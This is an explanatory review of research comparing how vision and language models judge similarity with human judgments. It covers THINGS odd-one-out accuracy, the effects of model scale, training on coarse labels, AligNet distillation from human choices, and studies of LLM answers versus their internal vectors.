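The models with the most training data all had similar scores. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that every image–text model and ViT-G/14 scored between 60 and 61.5 percent after probing, although the image–text datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures. The largest CLIP ResNet, at the low end of that range, reached 61.07 percent, while BASIC-L reached 61.24 percent with more than 16 times as much data.

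The vision models still score below VICE, which reaches about 64 percent, and below the noise ceiling of about 67 percent. The researchers suspect that even larger datasets won't close the gap and that models may need other kinds of supervision.

VICE is not quite a fair target, though, because it is fitted and tested on the same objects, while a probe is tested on new ones. This may account for some of the three-point gap between 61 and 64 percent. A linear probe may also fail to recover everything a model has learned, in which case the plateau partly reflects the limits of the probe.

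The best models, image–text models and ViT-G/14, made almost no errors on triplets where VICE predicted that people would be very consistent, even without any fitting. ImageNet models still made many. Further improvement in the best models must therefore come mostly from triplets on which people disagree more.

### Other tasks and single concepts

On the two sets of photographs that people had arranged on a screen, agreement again varied with the objective and the training data, while architecture and size made little difference. Among ImageNet models, ImageNet accuracy was again unrelated to agreement. After the researchers applied the transformations fitted on THINGS, the image–text models and ViT-G/14 agreed most with people on both sets.

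But an average over all of THINGS can hide large differences between concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets into 45 groups by the VICE dimension on which the two paired objects had the highest combined value. Models captured food and animals well but did poorly on sports-related and royal objects. For sports, image–text models and ViT-G/14 did far better than all the others. For vehicles, image–text models were among the worst without any fitting, and ResNets trained with a cosine softmax were the best.

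The researchers also used linear regression to predict each VICE dimension from the models' vectors. For most models, the regression explained over 70 percent of the variance in the dimensions that matter most for human choices, but it did worse on the less important ones. These include sports and royalty, so a model can miss them and lose little overall accuracy.

### Does it follow that scaling will not suffice?

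Making a model larger while keeping it on ImageNet doesn't reliably bring it closer to people. There is much less evidence about making models and datasets larger together. The comparison of size left out the image–text models, and only a few models in the collection were very large for the time. ViT-G/14 was the only one trained on JFT-3B, so there was no smaller model trained on the same data to help separate the effect of its size. Model families also differed in their training recipes, and the two sets of ResNets show how much a recipe can matter.

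Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided many of these problems by training over 600 models themselves. They varied the size of the model and the number of pictures independently, using subsets of ImageNet and EcoSet with as few as one picture per category. Then they compared the models with brain recordings and with behaviour. The match with the brain levelled off, but the match with behaviour kept improving, along the curve

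S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

Here S is the behavioural score, which has a maximum of 1, and C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The curve approaches perfect agreement as computation increases, but very slowly. Ten times as much computation removes about 13 percent of the remaining gap, and halving the gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much.

These results conflict with the older conclusion less than they seem to. Gokce and Schrimpf tested whether models and people confuse the same objects when recognising them in 240 pictures, not which objects people find similar. A model could make human-like mistakes without judging similarity as people do. They also found that extra data helped more than extra parameters. They estimate that, with ten times the computation, the best match with the brain would come from about five times as much data and a model twice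 as large. Larger models soon stopped improving when the data didn't grow with them, which fits the flat scores of the ImageNet families.

Results for the largest vision model in this literature fit the same pattern, again on a different measure. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) introduced ViT-22B, trained on about four billion pictures, and tested it on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People classify these pictures by shape 96 percent of the time, while most vision models do so only 20 to 30 percent of the time. One version of ViT-22B did so 87 percent of the time, the highest figure recorded for any model until then. Another version made the most human-like pattern of errors.

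More accurate models do not always make more human-like errors. On a test of how people group visual elements, Athreya and Malladi found that 34 of 45 models were more accurate than the human participants. Only four matched people's errors as closely as people match one another's.

### Newer models

Similarity scores for newer families mostly support the earlier finding about size, although the range of sizes is modest. The most controlled comparison comes from *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. The researchers trained small, base and large vision transformers on labelled ImageNet images and also scored several existing models. The last column shows accuracy after they fitted a linear transformation to human choices, using a slightly different method from the earlier probe.

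| Model | Training data | Nothing fitted | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet | 39.3% | 50.0% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 34.9% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 34.8% | 44.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | image–text pairs from the web | 43.2% | 61.5% |
| SigLIP So400m | image–text pairs from the web | 44.2% | 61.7% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | ImageNet, no labels | 46.8% | 56.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | larger collection, no labels | 51.2% | 60.5% |

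Among the ImageNet classifiers, the smallest model agreed with people most, and the largest, with nothing fitted, did barely better than guessing. A failure to learn doesn't explain the large model's result. The same researchers asked 473 people to judge new triplets of ImageNet photographs. When two of the three pictures showed the same category, ViT-L matched the majority choice 93.7 percent of the time, more than any other model did before further training. When all three showed different categories, it matched the majority only 35.5 percent of the time.

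Training a classifier to separate 1,000 classes puts little pressure on it to place related classes near each other. In the base model's vectors, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. THINGS triplets always show three different objects, so they test relations between objects that this training does little to shape. The low scores may also come partly from the researchers' use of the second-to-last layer, which tends to match human judgments less well than the last layer in standard classifiers. However, the larger models still did worse after the fitted transformation.

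SigLIP is a successor to CLIP with a different training loss. Two versions of it, So400m and ViT-B, learned from the same dataset, but So400m has about 400 million parameters in its image encoder and ViT-B has fewer than 100 million. So400m scored one point higher than ViT-B without fitting and 0.2 points higher after fitting. On the two sets of arranged photographs, its unfitted vectors agreed with people slightly less than ViT-B's did. The fitted scores are close to the plateau that Muttenthaler and colleagues had reported for older image–text models.

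The DINO models weaken the older finding about contrastive learning. They learn without labels or captions by matching the output of a second copy of the network, and they do not push different pictures apart. Even so, DINOv1 did about as well as the contrastive models trained on ImageNet, and DINOv2 did better. Contrast may have helped among the ResNet-50s, but it isn't necessary. The two DINO models in the table have the same architecture, so the rise from 56.8 to 60.5 percent after fitting comes from changes in the data and the training method. The table includes only one size of DINOv2, so it can't show how size affects agreement in that family. In Mehta and Bonner's comparison, the later DINOv3 agreed with people less than their eight-class networks did, although those networks had seen far fewer pictures.

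Larger models do seem to agree with people more once they are trained to match human judgments. After further training on simulated human choices, the order of the three ImageNet classifiers reversed, with ViT-L at 60.8 percent and ViT-S at 59.4. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) also reports that larger models agree with people more in most model families fine-tuned on human odd-one-out answers.

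Scores from different papers can't supply the missing comparisons, because they also depend on which triplets were used. In *Evaluating Human-Machine Representational Alignment in Hyperbolic Space*, Márton, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025) tested one CLIP model on two sets of THINGS triplets, without fitting anything to either set. It scored 51.7 percent on the first and 54.4 percent on the second. The choice of triplets alone made more difference than size did in the SigLIP or CLIP families.

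Even the ranking of training methods can change from test to test. On the newer odd-one-out task in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, unmodified DINOv2 scored 53.6 percent and unmodified SigLIP 47.1 percent. On the 500 THINGS triplets that Athreya and Malladi used, CLIP was the best vision encoder and DINOv2 was only average, but DINOv2 came first on a test of colour similarity. Chance can move a score on 500 triplets by about two points, but the change in ranking between tests of colour and meaning is probably real.

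No single feature of training explains everything that vision models have in common with people. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* broke down the object similarities in each of 162 models into 50 dimensions and measured how often each recurred in other models. Models with more of these shared dimensions predicted human similarity judgments better. But neither size, architecture, training objective, training data nor performance explained which dimensions recurred. The shared dimensions mostly captured recognisable concepts such as animals or food, while 78 percent of the least shared ones made no sense to human raters.

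## Can different training make vision models judge similarity more as people do?

Yes, researchers have raised vision models' agreement with people, mainly by training networks to tell only a few broad classes apart or by training them on human similarity judgments. Both methods raise agreement far more than making a model larger does. When a network has never seen a human similarity judgment, its agreement with people is a clue to what makes similarity human-like, but a network trained on such judgments may simply have learned to do well on the test.

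### Training on a few broad classes

Image classifiers usually learn the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, many of which are narrow, such as individual dog breeds. In *An extremely coarse feedback signal is sufficient for learning human-aligned visual representations*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) replaced the 1,000 classes with 2 to 64 broad ones. They derived the broad classes from the vectors of a pretrained model, usually CLIP or AlexNet.

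They ran the 1.26 million pictures in their copy of ImageNet through the pretrained model, scaled the resulting vectors to the same length, and computed their principal components. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first. In CLIP, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones. The second has big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other.

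Each component divides the pictures in half. A picture gets a 1 if it lies above the median on that component and a 0 if it does not. With n components, every picture has n such digits, b₁ to bₙ, and each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations is a class:

class number = 2ⁿ⁻¹b₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²b₂ + … + bₙ

Three components give eight classes, numbered 0 to 7. A picture with the digits 1, 0, 1 belongs to class 5. The classes differ in size because a picture's position on one component can be related to its position on another. Each CLIP class contained between 94,073 and 221,129 pictures.

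Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks, from random starting weights, to predict these classes, using the pretrained model only to supply the labels. The new networks resembled AlexNet and had about 30 million weights, roughly a tenth as many as the largest pretrained models in the comparison. All learned from the same pictures with the same training procedure. Only the final layer differed, because it needs one output per class.

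To compare the networks with people, the researchers averaged each network's vectors over all the photographs of each object in THINGS and correlated the resulting similarities with those from the 66-dimensional human embedding. They used 370 objects to choose the best layer of each network and the other 1,484 to score it.

Networks trained on only two classes agreed with people much more than networks trained on 1,000 classes. Agreement rose further with four and eight classes, then levelled off. On 380 objects, the Spearman correlation with people was 0.576 for a network trained on eight CLIP classes and 0.392 for one trained on the usual 1,000. The eight-class network also scored higher than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, although Mehta and Bonner did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

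The advantage over CLIP applies to unmodified vectors. CLIP's 14-point gain from a linear probe showed that it contains much more of the information people use than its raw similarities reflect. Training on broad classes may mainly give that information the right weight without a probe.

Coarse training also led to closer agreement with people than 1,000-class training in three designs besides the AlexNet-like one: a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network). However, the researchers trained only one network per condition. Networks trained on coarse labels for just ten pictures per ImageNet category (10,000 pictures, about 1 percent of the data) still agreed with people more than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

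### What the labels pass on

The labels behind the 10,000-picture result came from CLIP's principal components, which summarise what CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures. The result therefore does not show that human-like similarity needs very little experience. An eight-class label carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for a 1,000-class label. But as Mehta and Bonner point out, this limits the information in each label, not the knowledge used to draw the boundaries between classes.

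Labels from AlexNet are the best evidence that CLIP's knowledge isn't essential. AlexNet had learned from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its labels could not pass on anything from captions or a larger set of pictures. Yet networks trained on 2 to 64 AlexNet-derived classes agreed with people more than the 1,000-class network did. Labels from a supervised vision transformer also increased agreement, as did labels from DINOv3 when there were eight or more classes. With two or four DINOv3 classes, the gain was not significant.

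The class boundaries do have to follow the content of the pictures. Networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels, which mostly reflect colour and layout, matched brain recordings much less well than networks trained on the other labels.

Mehta and Bonner also tested labels that required no pretrained vision model. They used WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of English nouns, to replace each ImageNet category with a broader term at a fixed depth, which gave 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 or 57 classes. On THINGS, networks trained with ten or more of these classes beat those trained with 1,000 classes, whereas two classes were enough when the labels came from CLIP or AlexNet. Broad human categories therefore help too, but the first few divisions from a vision model seem especially useful. Mehta and Bonner's handmade labels, based on whether a thing is natural, large or found indoors, also relied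 on a model, since they were corrected from a language model's draft.

Coarse training produces a different arrangement of objects from the one inside a 1,000-class network, not just a less detailed version of it. The researchers tested this by reducing both kinds of network to their first few principal components. With three or more components, the coarsely trained network agreed with people more. Because the comparison was with the 1,000-class network, it doesn't show how much of the arrangement comes from the model that supplied the labels.

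### A measure that rewards broad categories

The high scores may also be partly due to the measure. The 1,484 test objects form about 1.1 million pairs, most of which cross broad categories, such as an animal and a tool. A network can do well on these pairs by rating animals and tools as dissimilar, even if it doesn't capture which animals people find alike.

Suppose a third invented model, given the same four objects as the earlier two, distinguishes only between living and nonliving things. It rates cat–dog and candelabra–table as equally similar, and the other four pairs as equally dissimilar. Its Spearman correlation with people's ranking is still 0.83, and it matches all four of their odd-one-out choices.

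For each of the 1,854 objects, Mehta and Bonner correlated the networks' ratings of its similarity to all the others with people's. The eight-class network matched people better than the 1,000-class one for 82 percent of objects, and on average in every broad category, so the result did not come from only a few categories. But each animal, for example, is still compared mostly with things that are not animals, so a network that separates the categories well has an advantage here too. Triplets of similar things would test finer judgments better. Mehta and Bonner accept that people's ability to recognise things in detail requires learning more than a handful of broad distinctions.

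### Training on human judgments

The more direct method is to train models on people's choices. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example of the mismatch this training is meant to correct. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

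Fine-tuning a model directly on the THINGS choices works badly. There are millions of choices but only 1,854 photographs, so a large model soon overfits to the photographs and loses skills it had before. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025) therefore uses the human choices to build a teacher model, which then generates a dataset, AligNet, for training other models.

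The teacher is SigLIP So400m with a linear transformation fitted to THINGS. The earlier linear probe was trained on single choices, but this transformation is trained to reproduce the probabilities that VICE estimated for all three answers. If people are split 60, 30 and 10 per cent over a triplet, the teacher should give similar probabilities. The regularisation also differs. It pulls the matrix W towards a matrix that stretches all directions equally, whereas the earlier penalty pulled W towards zero. Stretching all directions equally leaves the order of similarities unchanged, so this helps to preserve SigLIP's existing information about which pictures are close neighbours.

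Next, the researchers ran the ImageNet pictures through the teacher and grouped them into clusters of similar pictures. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers instead of asking people to judge.

In the last step, called distillation, other models learn to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For each triplet, the penalty is

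Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for an answer, q is the student model's, and the sum runs over the three answers. The penalty is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a student that gives one third to each answer has a penalty of 0.20. A student that gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 picks the same odd one out as the teacher but has a penalty of 0.96, because it is far too confident. A second penalty grows as the student's weights move away from their starting values, which limits how much it forgets.

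### Scores before and after

The researchers tested the students on Levels, the dataset of 473 people's judgments of ImageNet photographs described earlier. Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches the majority.

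The table gives odd-one-out accuracy before and after AligNet training, in percent. CapPa is a model trained to write captions for pictures.

| Model | THINGS | Levels, coarse | Levels, fine | Levels, class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39.3 → 59.4 | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
| ViT-B | 34.9 → 60.5 | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| ViT-L | 34.8 → 60.8 | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
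| CapPa ViT-B | 40.6 → 62.1 | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 46.8 → 60.6 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 51.2 → 62.1 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.2 → 62.5 | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |

For most models the biggest gains on Levels were on coarse triplets, the kind most like those in THINGS. ViT-L went from the worst score on coarse triplets to the best. Scores on fine triplets improved less, and DINOv1, previously the best on these, did not improve at all. Training also narrowed the spread of the models' THINGS scores from more than 16 points to about three.

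Individual participants agreed with the majority of the others on 61.9 percent of coarse triplets, 65.9 percent of fine triplets and 89.2 percent of class-boundary triplets. Every student model scored above the human figures on coarse and class-boundary triplets, but a model can do this just by choosing the most popular answer.

The students' confidence also became more human-like after AligNet training. People took a median of 2.0 seconds on class-boundary triplets and 3.3 seconds on coarse ones, and they were slower on triplets they disagreed about. Before the training, the models' uncertainty about coarse triplets was almost uncorrelated with people's response times. Afterwards, the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.5.

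### How much the human choices contribute

AligNet student models learn from a strong image–text model and from triplets chosen to contrast clusters, as well as from human choices. To separate these effects, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary SigLIP as the teacher, without the transformation fitted to human choices.

Training without any human choices produced much of the gain for the ImageNet classifiers. It raised ViT-B's accuracy on THINGS from 34.9 to 47.5 percent, about half of the improvement from full AligNet training, and produced nearly two thirds of the improvement on coarse Levels triplets. But it lowered DINOv2's agreement with people on THINGS and on all three kinds of Levels triplets, so DINOv2's gains from full AligNet training depended on the human data.

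A further experiment compared the two versions of ViT-B on 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from a single ImageNet category. The researchers chose the pairs on which the versions disagreed most about similarity. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures were in meaning, ignoring superficial features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the model trained with human choices and at −0.12 with those from the other model. Choosing the largest disagreements exaggerates the typical difference between the models, but the result is still striking because THINGS contains no comparisons between pictures of the same kind of object.

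Models trained on large collections may not need full retraining. With a linear transformation fitted to THINGS, SigLIP ViT-B scored one point below its result after AligNet training, and the differences for CapPa and DINOv2 were 1.1 and 1.6 points. The ImageNet classifiers gained much more from retraining. The difference for the ViT-B classifier was 15 points, which suggests that its vectors lacked information that the other models already had.

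### Effects on other tasks

Training on human judgments can also make a model more useful, depending on the method. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, by Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, introduced an earlier method called gLocal, which fits a linear transformation to human choices while keeping close neighbours together. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested models aligned by three methods on tasks that involve learning categories or rewards from pictures. Only gLocal made models more accurate than their unaligned versions.

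The AligNet researchers tested their student models more widely. In one-shot learning, a simple classifier learns from a model's vectors for one labelled example of each class. AligNet training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on a set of cat and dog breeds rose 2.7-fold. With ten examples per class, the average gain was 2.4 points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L, so larger models benefited more.

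The students also did better on unfamiliar examples. All the models improved on a group of tests in which a classifier might learn what a dog is from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. They also improved by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that vision models tend to get wrong. But the SigLIP models became slightly worse at recognising corrupted pictures and artistic renditions, and the newer SigLIP 2 gained little or nothing on such robustness tests.

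Most of the one-shot improvement came from SigLIP's knowledge and the method of passing it on, since it appeared even when the teacher had never learned from human choices. Adding the human choices had a consistent but much smaller effect, helping in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset.

Agreement with people may also make models easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested how well 377 people could make sense of features inside six vision transformers. Models that agreed more with people on coarse similarity had more interpretable features, while performance on standard tasks was not related to interpretability. With only six models, all trained in different ways, the correlation could have many causes.

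### Training on brain recordings

Brain activity can replace similarity judgments as the training signal. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, used brain scans of three people who looked at 1,200 photographs from 150 categories. Their method matches a model's vectors for pictures with the corresponding brain patterns, then adjusts the model so that things close together in the brain data are also close together in the model.

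CLIP's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 43.7 to 49.9 percent. This gain was much smaller than AligNet's, but CLIP had not been trained on any odd-one-out choices. CLIP also became better at sorting unseen objects into broad categories from one example. Making models larger had not helped with this. When DINOv2 was scaled from 22 million to 304 million weights, its one-shot accuracy rose from 74.9 to 85.9 percent on specific categories such as socks and swans, but fell from 54.4 to 52.8 percent on broad ones such as clothing and birds.

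Some of the improvement could come from extra training on labelled pictures rather than from the brain data, because the method uses category labels to decide which pictures and scans belong together. Chen and colleagues also note that the scans are specific to each person, which makes the method hard to scale up.

### When the target is also the training signal

A rise in THINGS accuracy after AligNet training mainly shows that the models can learn what the teacher learned from THINGS. It cannot show that human-like similarity judgments emerge from seeing many pictures, or that the models reach their judgments the way people do. The training also raised accuracy only slightly above the earlier plateau. The best student reached 62.5 percent, compared with 61.7 for the teacher and about 61 for the best models with a linear probe.

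Tests that differ more from the students' training are more informative. Levels uses new participants and new photographs, but the task is the same and the pictures come from ImageNet, like the students' training pictures. The two sets of photographs that people arranged on a screen differ in both task and source. ViT-B's correlation with people rose from about 0.05 to 0.75 on one of these sets and 0.66 on the other, so the students had learned more than how to answer odd-one-out questions.

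When compared with existing human ratings of similarity within single categories, AligNet training improved agreement for animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruits, vegetables or furniture. The researchers suspect that THINGS contains too few examples of these. The training also teaches models the average judgments of one group of people, without allowing for differences between people or for context.

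A model can score high even if it has learned rather little about pictures. The researchers trained a ViT-B from random weights on AligNet alone. Its choices on THINGS matched people's almost as often as those of the students that had started from pretrained models. But given one example of each ImageNet class, it classified only about 27 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 56 percent for a SigLIP model of the same size.

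## Do larger language models agree with people more?

Larger language models tend to answer more as people would when researchers put the similarity question in words, but much of the improvement occurs by about four billion parameters. Size makes little difference when researchers measure similarity from the models' internal vectors. Vision models' scores hardly changed with size. Most of the evidence comes from two 2025 papers. Studdiford and colleagues asked 77 open models for their choices. *Cat, Rat, Meow*, by Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, examined both the answers and the vectors of smaller models.

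### Size alone and alongside other ingredients

Studdiford and colleagues tested models with about 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They scored each model with a Procrustes R², which compares the human embedding of 128 THINGS objects with an embedding fitted to the model's answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored highest, at 0.49, so its embedding left about half of the spread of the human points unexplained.

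The researchers first correlated the scores with one ingredient at a time.

| Ingredient | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|
| Layer width (numbers per word in each layer) | 0.54 |
| Attention heads per layer | 0.52 |
| Parameter count | 0.45 |
| Number of layers | 0.41 |
| Width of the feed-forward blocks | 0.40 |
| Context length | 0.35 |
| Amount of training text | 0.33 |
| Vocabulary size | 0.10 |

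Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other words, and feed-forward blocks process each word separately. Context length is how much text a model can take in at once. Parameter count alone accounts for about 20 percent of the variation in scores (0.45²). An earlier version of the paper gives nearly the same correlation for parameter count, 0.44, but only 0.11 for attention heads, so the exact order of the list means little.

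Because these characteristics tend to be correlated, the researchers predicted the score from all of them at once, with a separate baseline for each model family. This regression explained 78 percent of the variation in the score. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor and was associated with a score 0.13 higher. Layer width, feed-forward width and context length were each associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.05, apparently per standard deviation. Having more attention heads was now associated with a slightly lower score. Parameter count, number of layers and amount of training text were no longer significant predictors.

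The pattern was similar when the researchers repeated the test with 213 words for emotions. Layer width again correlated with agreement at more than 0.5, and the effect of instruction tuning in the joint regression was even larger, at 0.235.

### How size can matter alone and then drop out

Size alone can predict agreement but add nothing once the regression includes width and instruction tuning, if larger models also tend to be wider and instruction-tuned. Suppose that every model starts with an agreement score of 0.15, wide models get 0.10 more, instruction-tuned models get 0.15 more, and size has no effect of its own. The eight invented models below follow this rule.

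| Model | Size | Wide? | Instruction-tuned? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | no | no | 0.15 |
| B | small | no | no | 0.15 |
| C | small | no | yes | 0.30 |
| D | small | yes | no | 0.25 |
| E | large | yes | yes | 0.40 |
| F | large | yes | yes | 0.40 |
| G | large | yes | no | 0.25 |
| H | large | no | yes | 0.30 |

The large models average 0.34 and the small ones 0.21, and size correlates with the score at 0.69. But D scores the same as G, and C the same as H, although the models in each pair differ in size. D and G are both wide and untuned, while C and H are both narrow and tuned. A regression that includes width and tuning therefore shows no effect of size.

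In real models, however, width is part of what makes a model large. Leaving aside the table of word vectors, the parameter count of a standard language model is roughly

N ≈ 12 × L × d²

where L is the number of layers and d is the layer width. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion parameters, and doubling the width would quadruple that number. Once a regression includes width and number of layers, parameter count has little left to explain. The joint result therefore doesn't show that making a model larger is useless, because the usual way of doing so also makes it wider.

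Instruction tuning is a more serious rival explanation, since it barely changes a model's size. Studdiford and colleagues report only low to moderate overlap among their predictors, so the regression could partly separate their effects. They also stress that the evidence is correlational, and suggest training new models that differ in one factor at a time.

### Most of the gain comes early

Models from the same family offer a cleaner comparison because they share much of their design and training. The R² scores in the table below come from the full ranking by Studdiford and colleagues. "Base" means the model has had no instruction tuning, and sizes are in billions of parameters.

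| Family | Version | Sizes | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | base | 0.27, 4, 12, 27 | 0.092, 0.147, 0.127, 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 | tuned | 0.27, 4, 12, 27 | 0.085, 0.438, 0.431, 0.460 |
| Gemma 2 | base | 2, 9, 27 | 0.126, 0.178, 0.369 |
| Gemma 2 | tuned | 2, 9, 27 | 0.321, 0.440, 0.433 |
| Qwen 2.5 | base | 7, 14 | 0.104, 0.363 |
| Qwen 2.5 | tuned | 7, 14 | 0.459, 0.492 |
| OLMo 2 | tuned | 7, 13, 32 | 0.241, 0.414, 0.423 |
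| Flan-T5 | tuned | 0.1, 0.8, 2.85, 11 | 0.111, 0.199, 0.265, 0.302 |

Among the tuned Gemma 3 models, nearly all of the improvement came between 270 million and 4 billion parameters. The largest has almost seven times as many parameters as the 4B model but scored only 0.022 higher. Microsoft's Phi models also improved little with size. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 0.457, and Phi-3.5-MoE, with 42 billion, scored 0.468. But Flan-T5, an older family, kept improving up to its largest size, and OLMo 2 improved sharply between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

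Among base models, the effect of size varied by family. Size made no difference among Gemma 3 models above the smallest, but the largest Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models did far better than the smaller ones. The 18 top-ranked models were all instruction-tuned.

### The same question asked of the vectors

Linhardt and colleagues compared models' answers with their vectors, using an existing set of human judgments about words. For each triplet, at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, the anchor. After removing ties, the researchers had 2,539 triplets and scored models by how often they matched the majority. Guessing gives 0.5, and the average person scores 0.82.

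The researchers fed each word to the model by itself to get its vector, then subtracted the average vector of all the words, because a component that every word shares can dominate the cosine. They counted the option whose vector had the higher cosine with the anchor's as the model's choice. They repeated this across the model's layers and reported the layer with the best score. To collect answers, they put the question to the 15 of the 32 models that were instruction-tuned and counted any unreadable reply as wrong.

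| Instruction-tuned model | Vectors | Answers | Share of answers unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

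The answers improve steadily with size, but the vectors barely change. With this many triplets, chance can move a score by one or two points, which is at least as large as most of the differences in the vector column. Among models without instruction tuning, OpenELM-450M had the best vectors, scoring 0.82, while the 3B version scored 0.77. Reporting the best layer should slightly favour large models, which usually have more layers to choose from, so it can't explain why size made so little difference to the vectors.

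Vectors that score near the human average can still differ from human judgments. Most people judged "meow" closer in meaning to "cat" than "rat" is, but the vectors of every model without instruction tuning put "rat" closer. All of these models also differed from people on whether "lint" or "dishwasher" is closer to "dryer". The researchers suggest that people sometimes match words by association where models match them by type, but they base this on only a handful of examples.

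The vectors also captured little of how divided people were. For each triplet, Linhardt and colleagues took the difference between the two options' votes as a share of all votes. If 15 people choose one option and two the other, this is 13/17, or 0.76. They compared it with how clearly a model's vectors favoured one option:

1 − (smaller distance to the anchor) / (larger distance to the anchor)

Distance here is one minus the cosine. The value is 0.5 if the options lie at distances of 0.3 and 0.6, and zero if they are equally far away. Across triplets, the two quantities correlated at less than 0.4 in every model, whatever its size. A model's vectors can therefore match the majority as often as a typical person does but only weakly indicate which questions people find hard.

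### Does size help a model judge similarity or answer the question?

The table of vectors and answers suggests that small models already arrange words much as people do, and that larger models are better at using this arrangement when answering questions. Linhardt and colleagues favour this reading, suggesting that small models may hold more knowledge than their answers show, and that a model's answers may agree with people at most about as well as its vectors do.

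An older experiment fits this view. In *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, McKnight and Fyshe (2024) wanted a language model to answer the THINGS triplets in words. Three models with seven billion parameters struggled to give coherent answers, but larger models such as Falcon-40B succeeded. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 for its convenience, but its answers depended so much on the order of the objects that they asked about each triplet in all six orders and took the most common choice. An embedding fitted to these choices had an RSA correlation of 0.42 with human embeddings. By 2025, Qwen-2.5-7B could answer such questions well, so the model size needed for the task has fallen as training has improved.

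Some failures are clearly due to answer format. After instruction tuning, OpenELM's vectors scored between 0.77 and 0.81, but its answers scored zero because almost none of them followed the required format. Most of the other models also scored around zero when the researchers gave them only the question people answered, without the added instruction to reply with one word.

Formatting errors can't explain the smallest Qwen model's poor result, though. Only 4 percent of its answers were unreadable, and the rest matched the majority's choice between the two words about 46 percent of the time, slightly less than the 50 percent expected from guessing. To answer, a model has to make a comparison as well as follow the instructions, and the comparison is arguably part of judging similarity. On this view, a larger model that answers better is also better at judging similarity.

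The vectors may also be a poor test of the effect of model size. CLIP's vectors matched people's judgments much better after researchers fitted a linear probe, and the vectors of larger language models could likewise contain more of the information people use, even if the cosine similarities between them don't reflect it. Linhardt and colleagues did not fit a probe, and the largest model in their table has only nine billion parameters.

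A model's answers can also score higher than its vectors for single words. Linhardt and colleagues tested two small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both are versions of Qwen's mathematics models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The 7B version's vectors scored 0.71, but its answers scored 0.80. The researchers speculate that when a model can reason before it answers, the relevant information doesn't have to be as easy to read from its vectors. The models' mathematical training could also explain their vectors' low scores.

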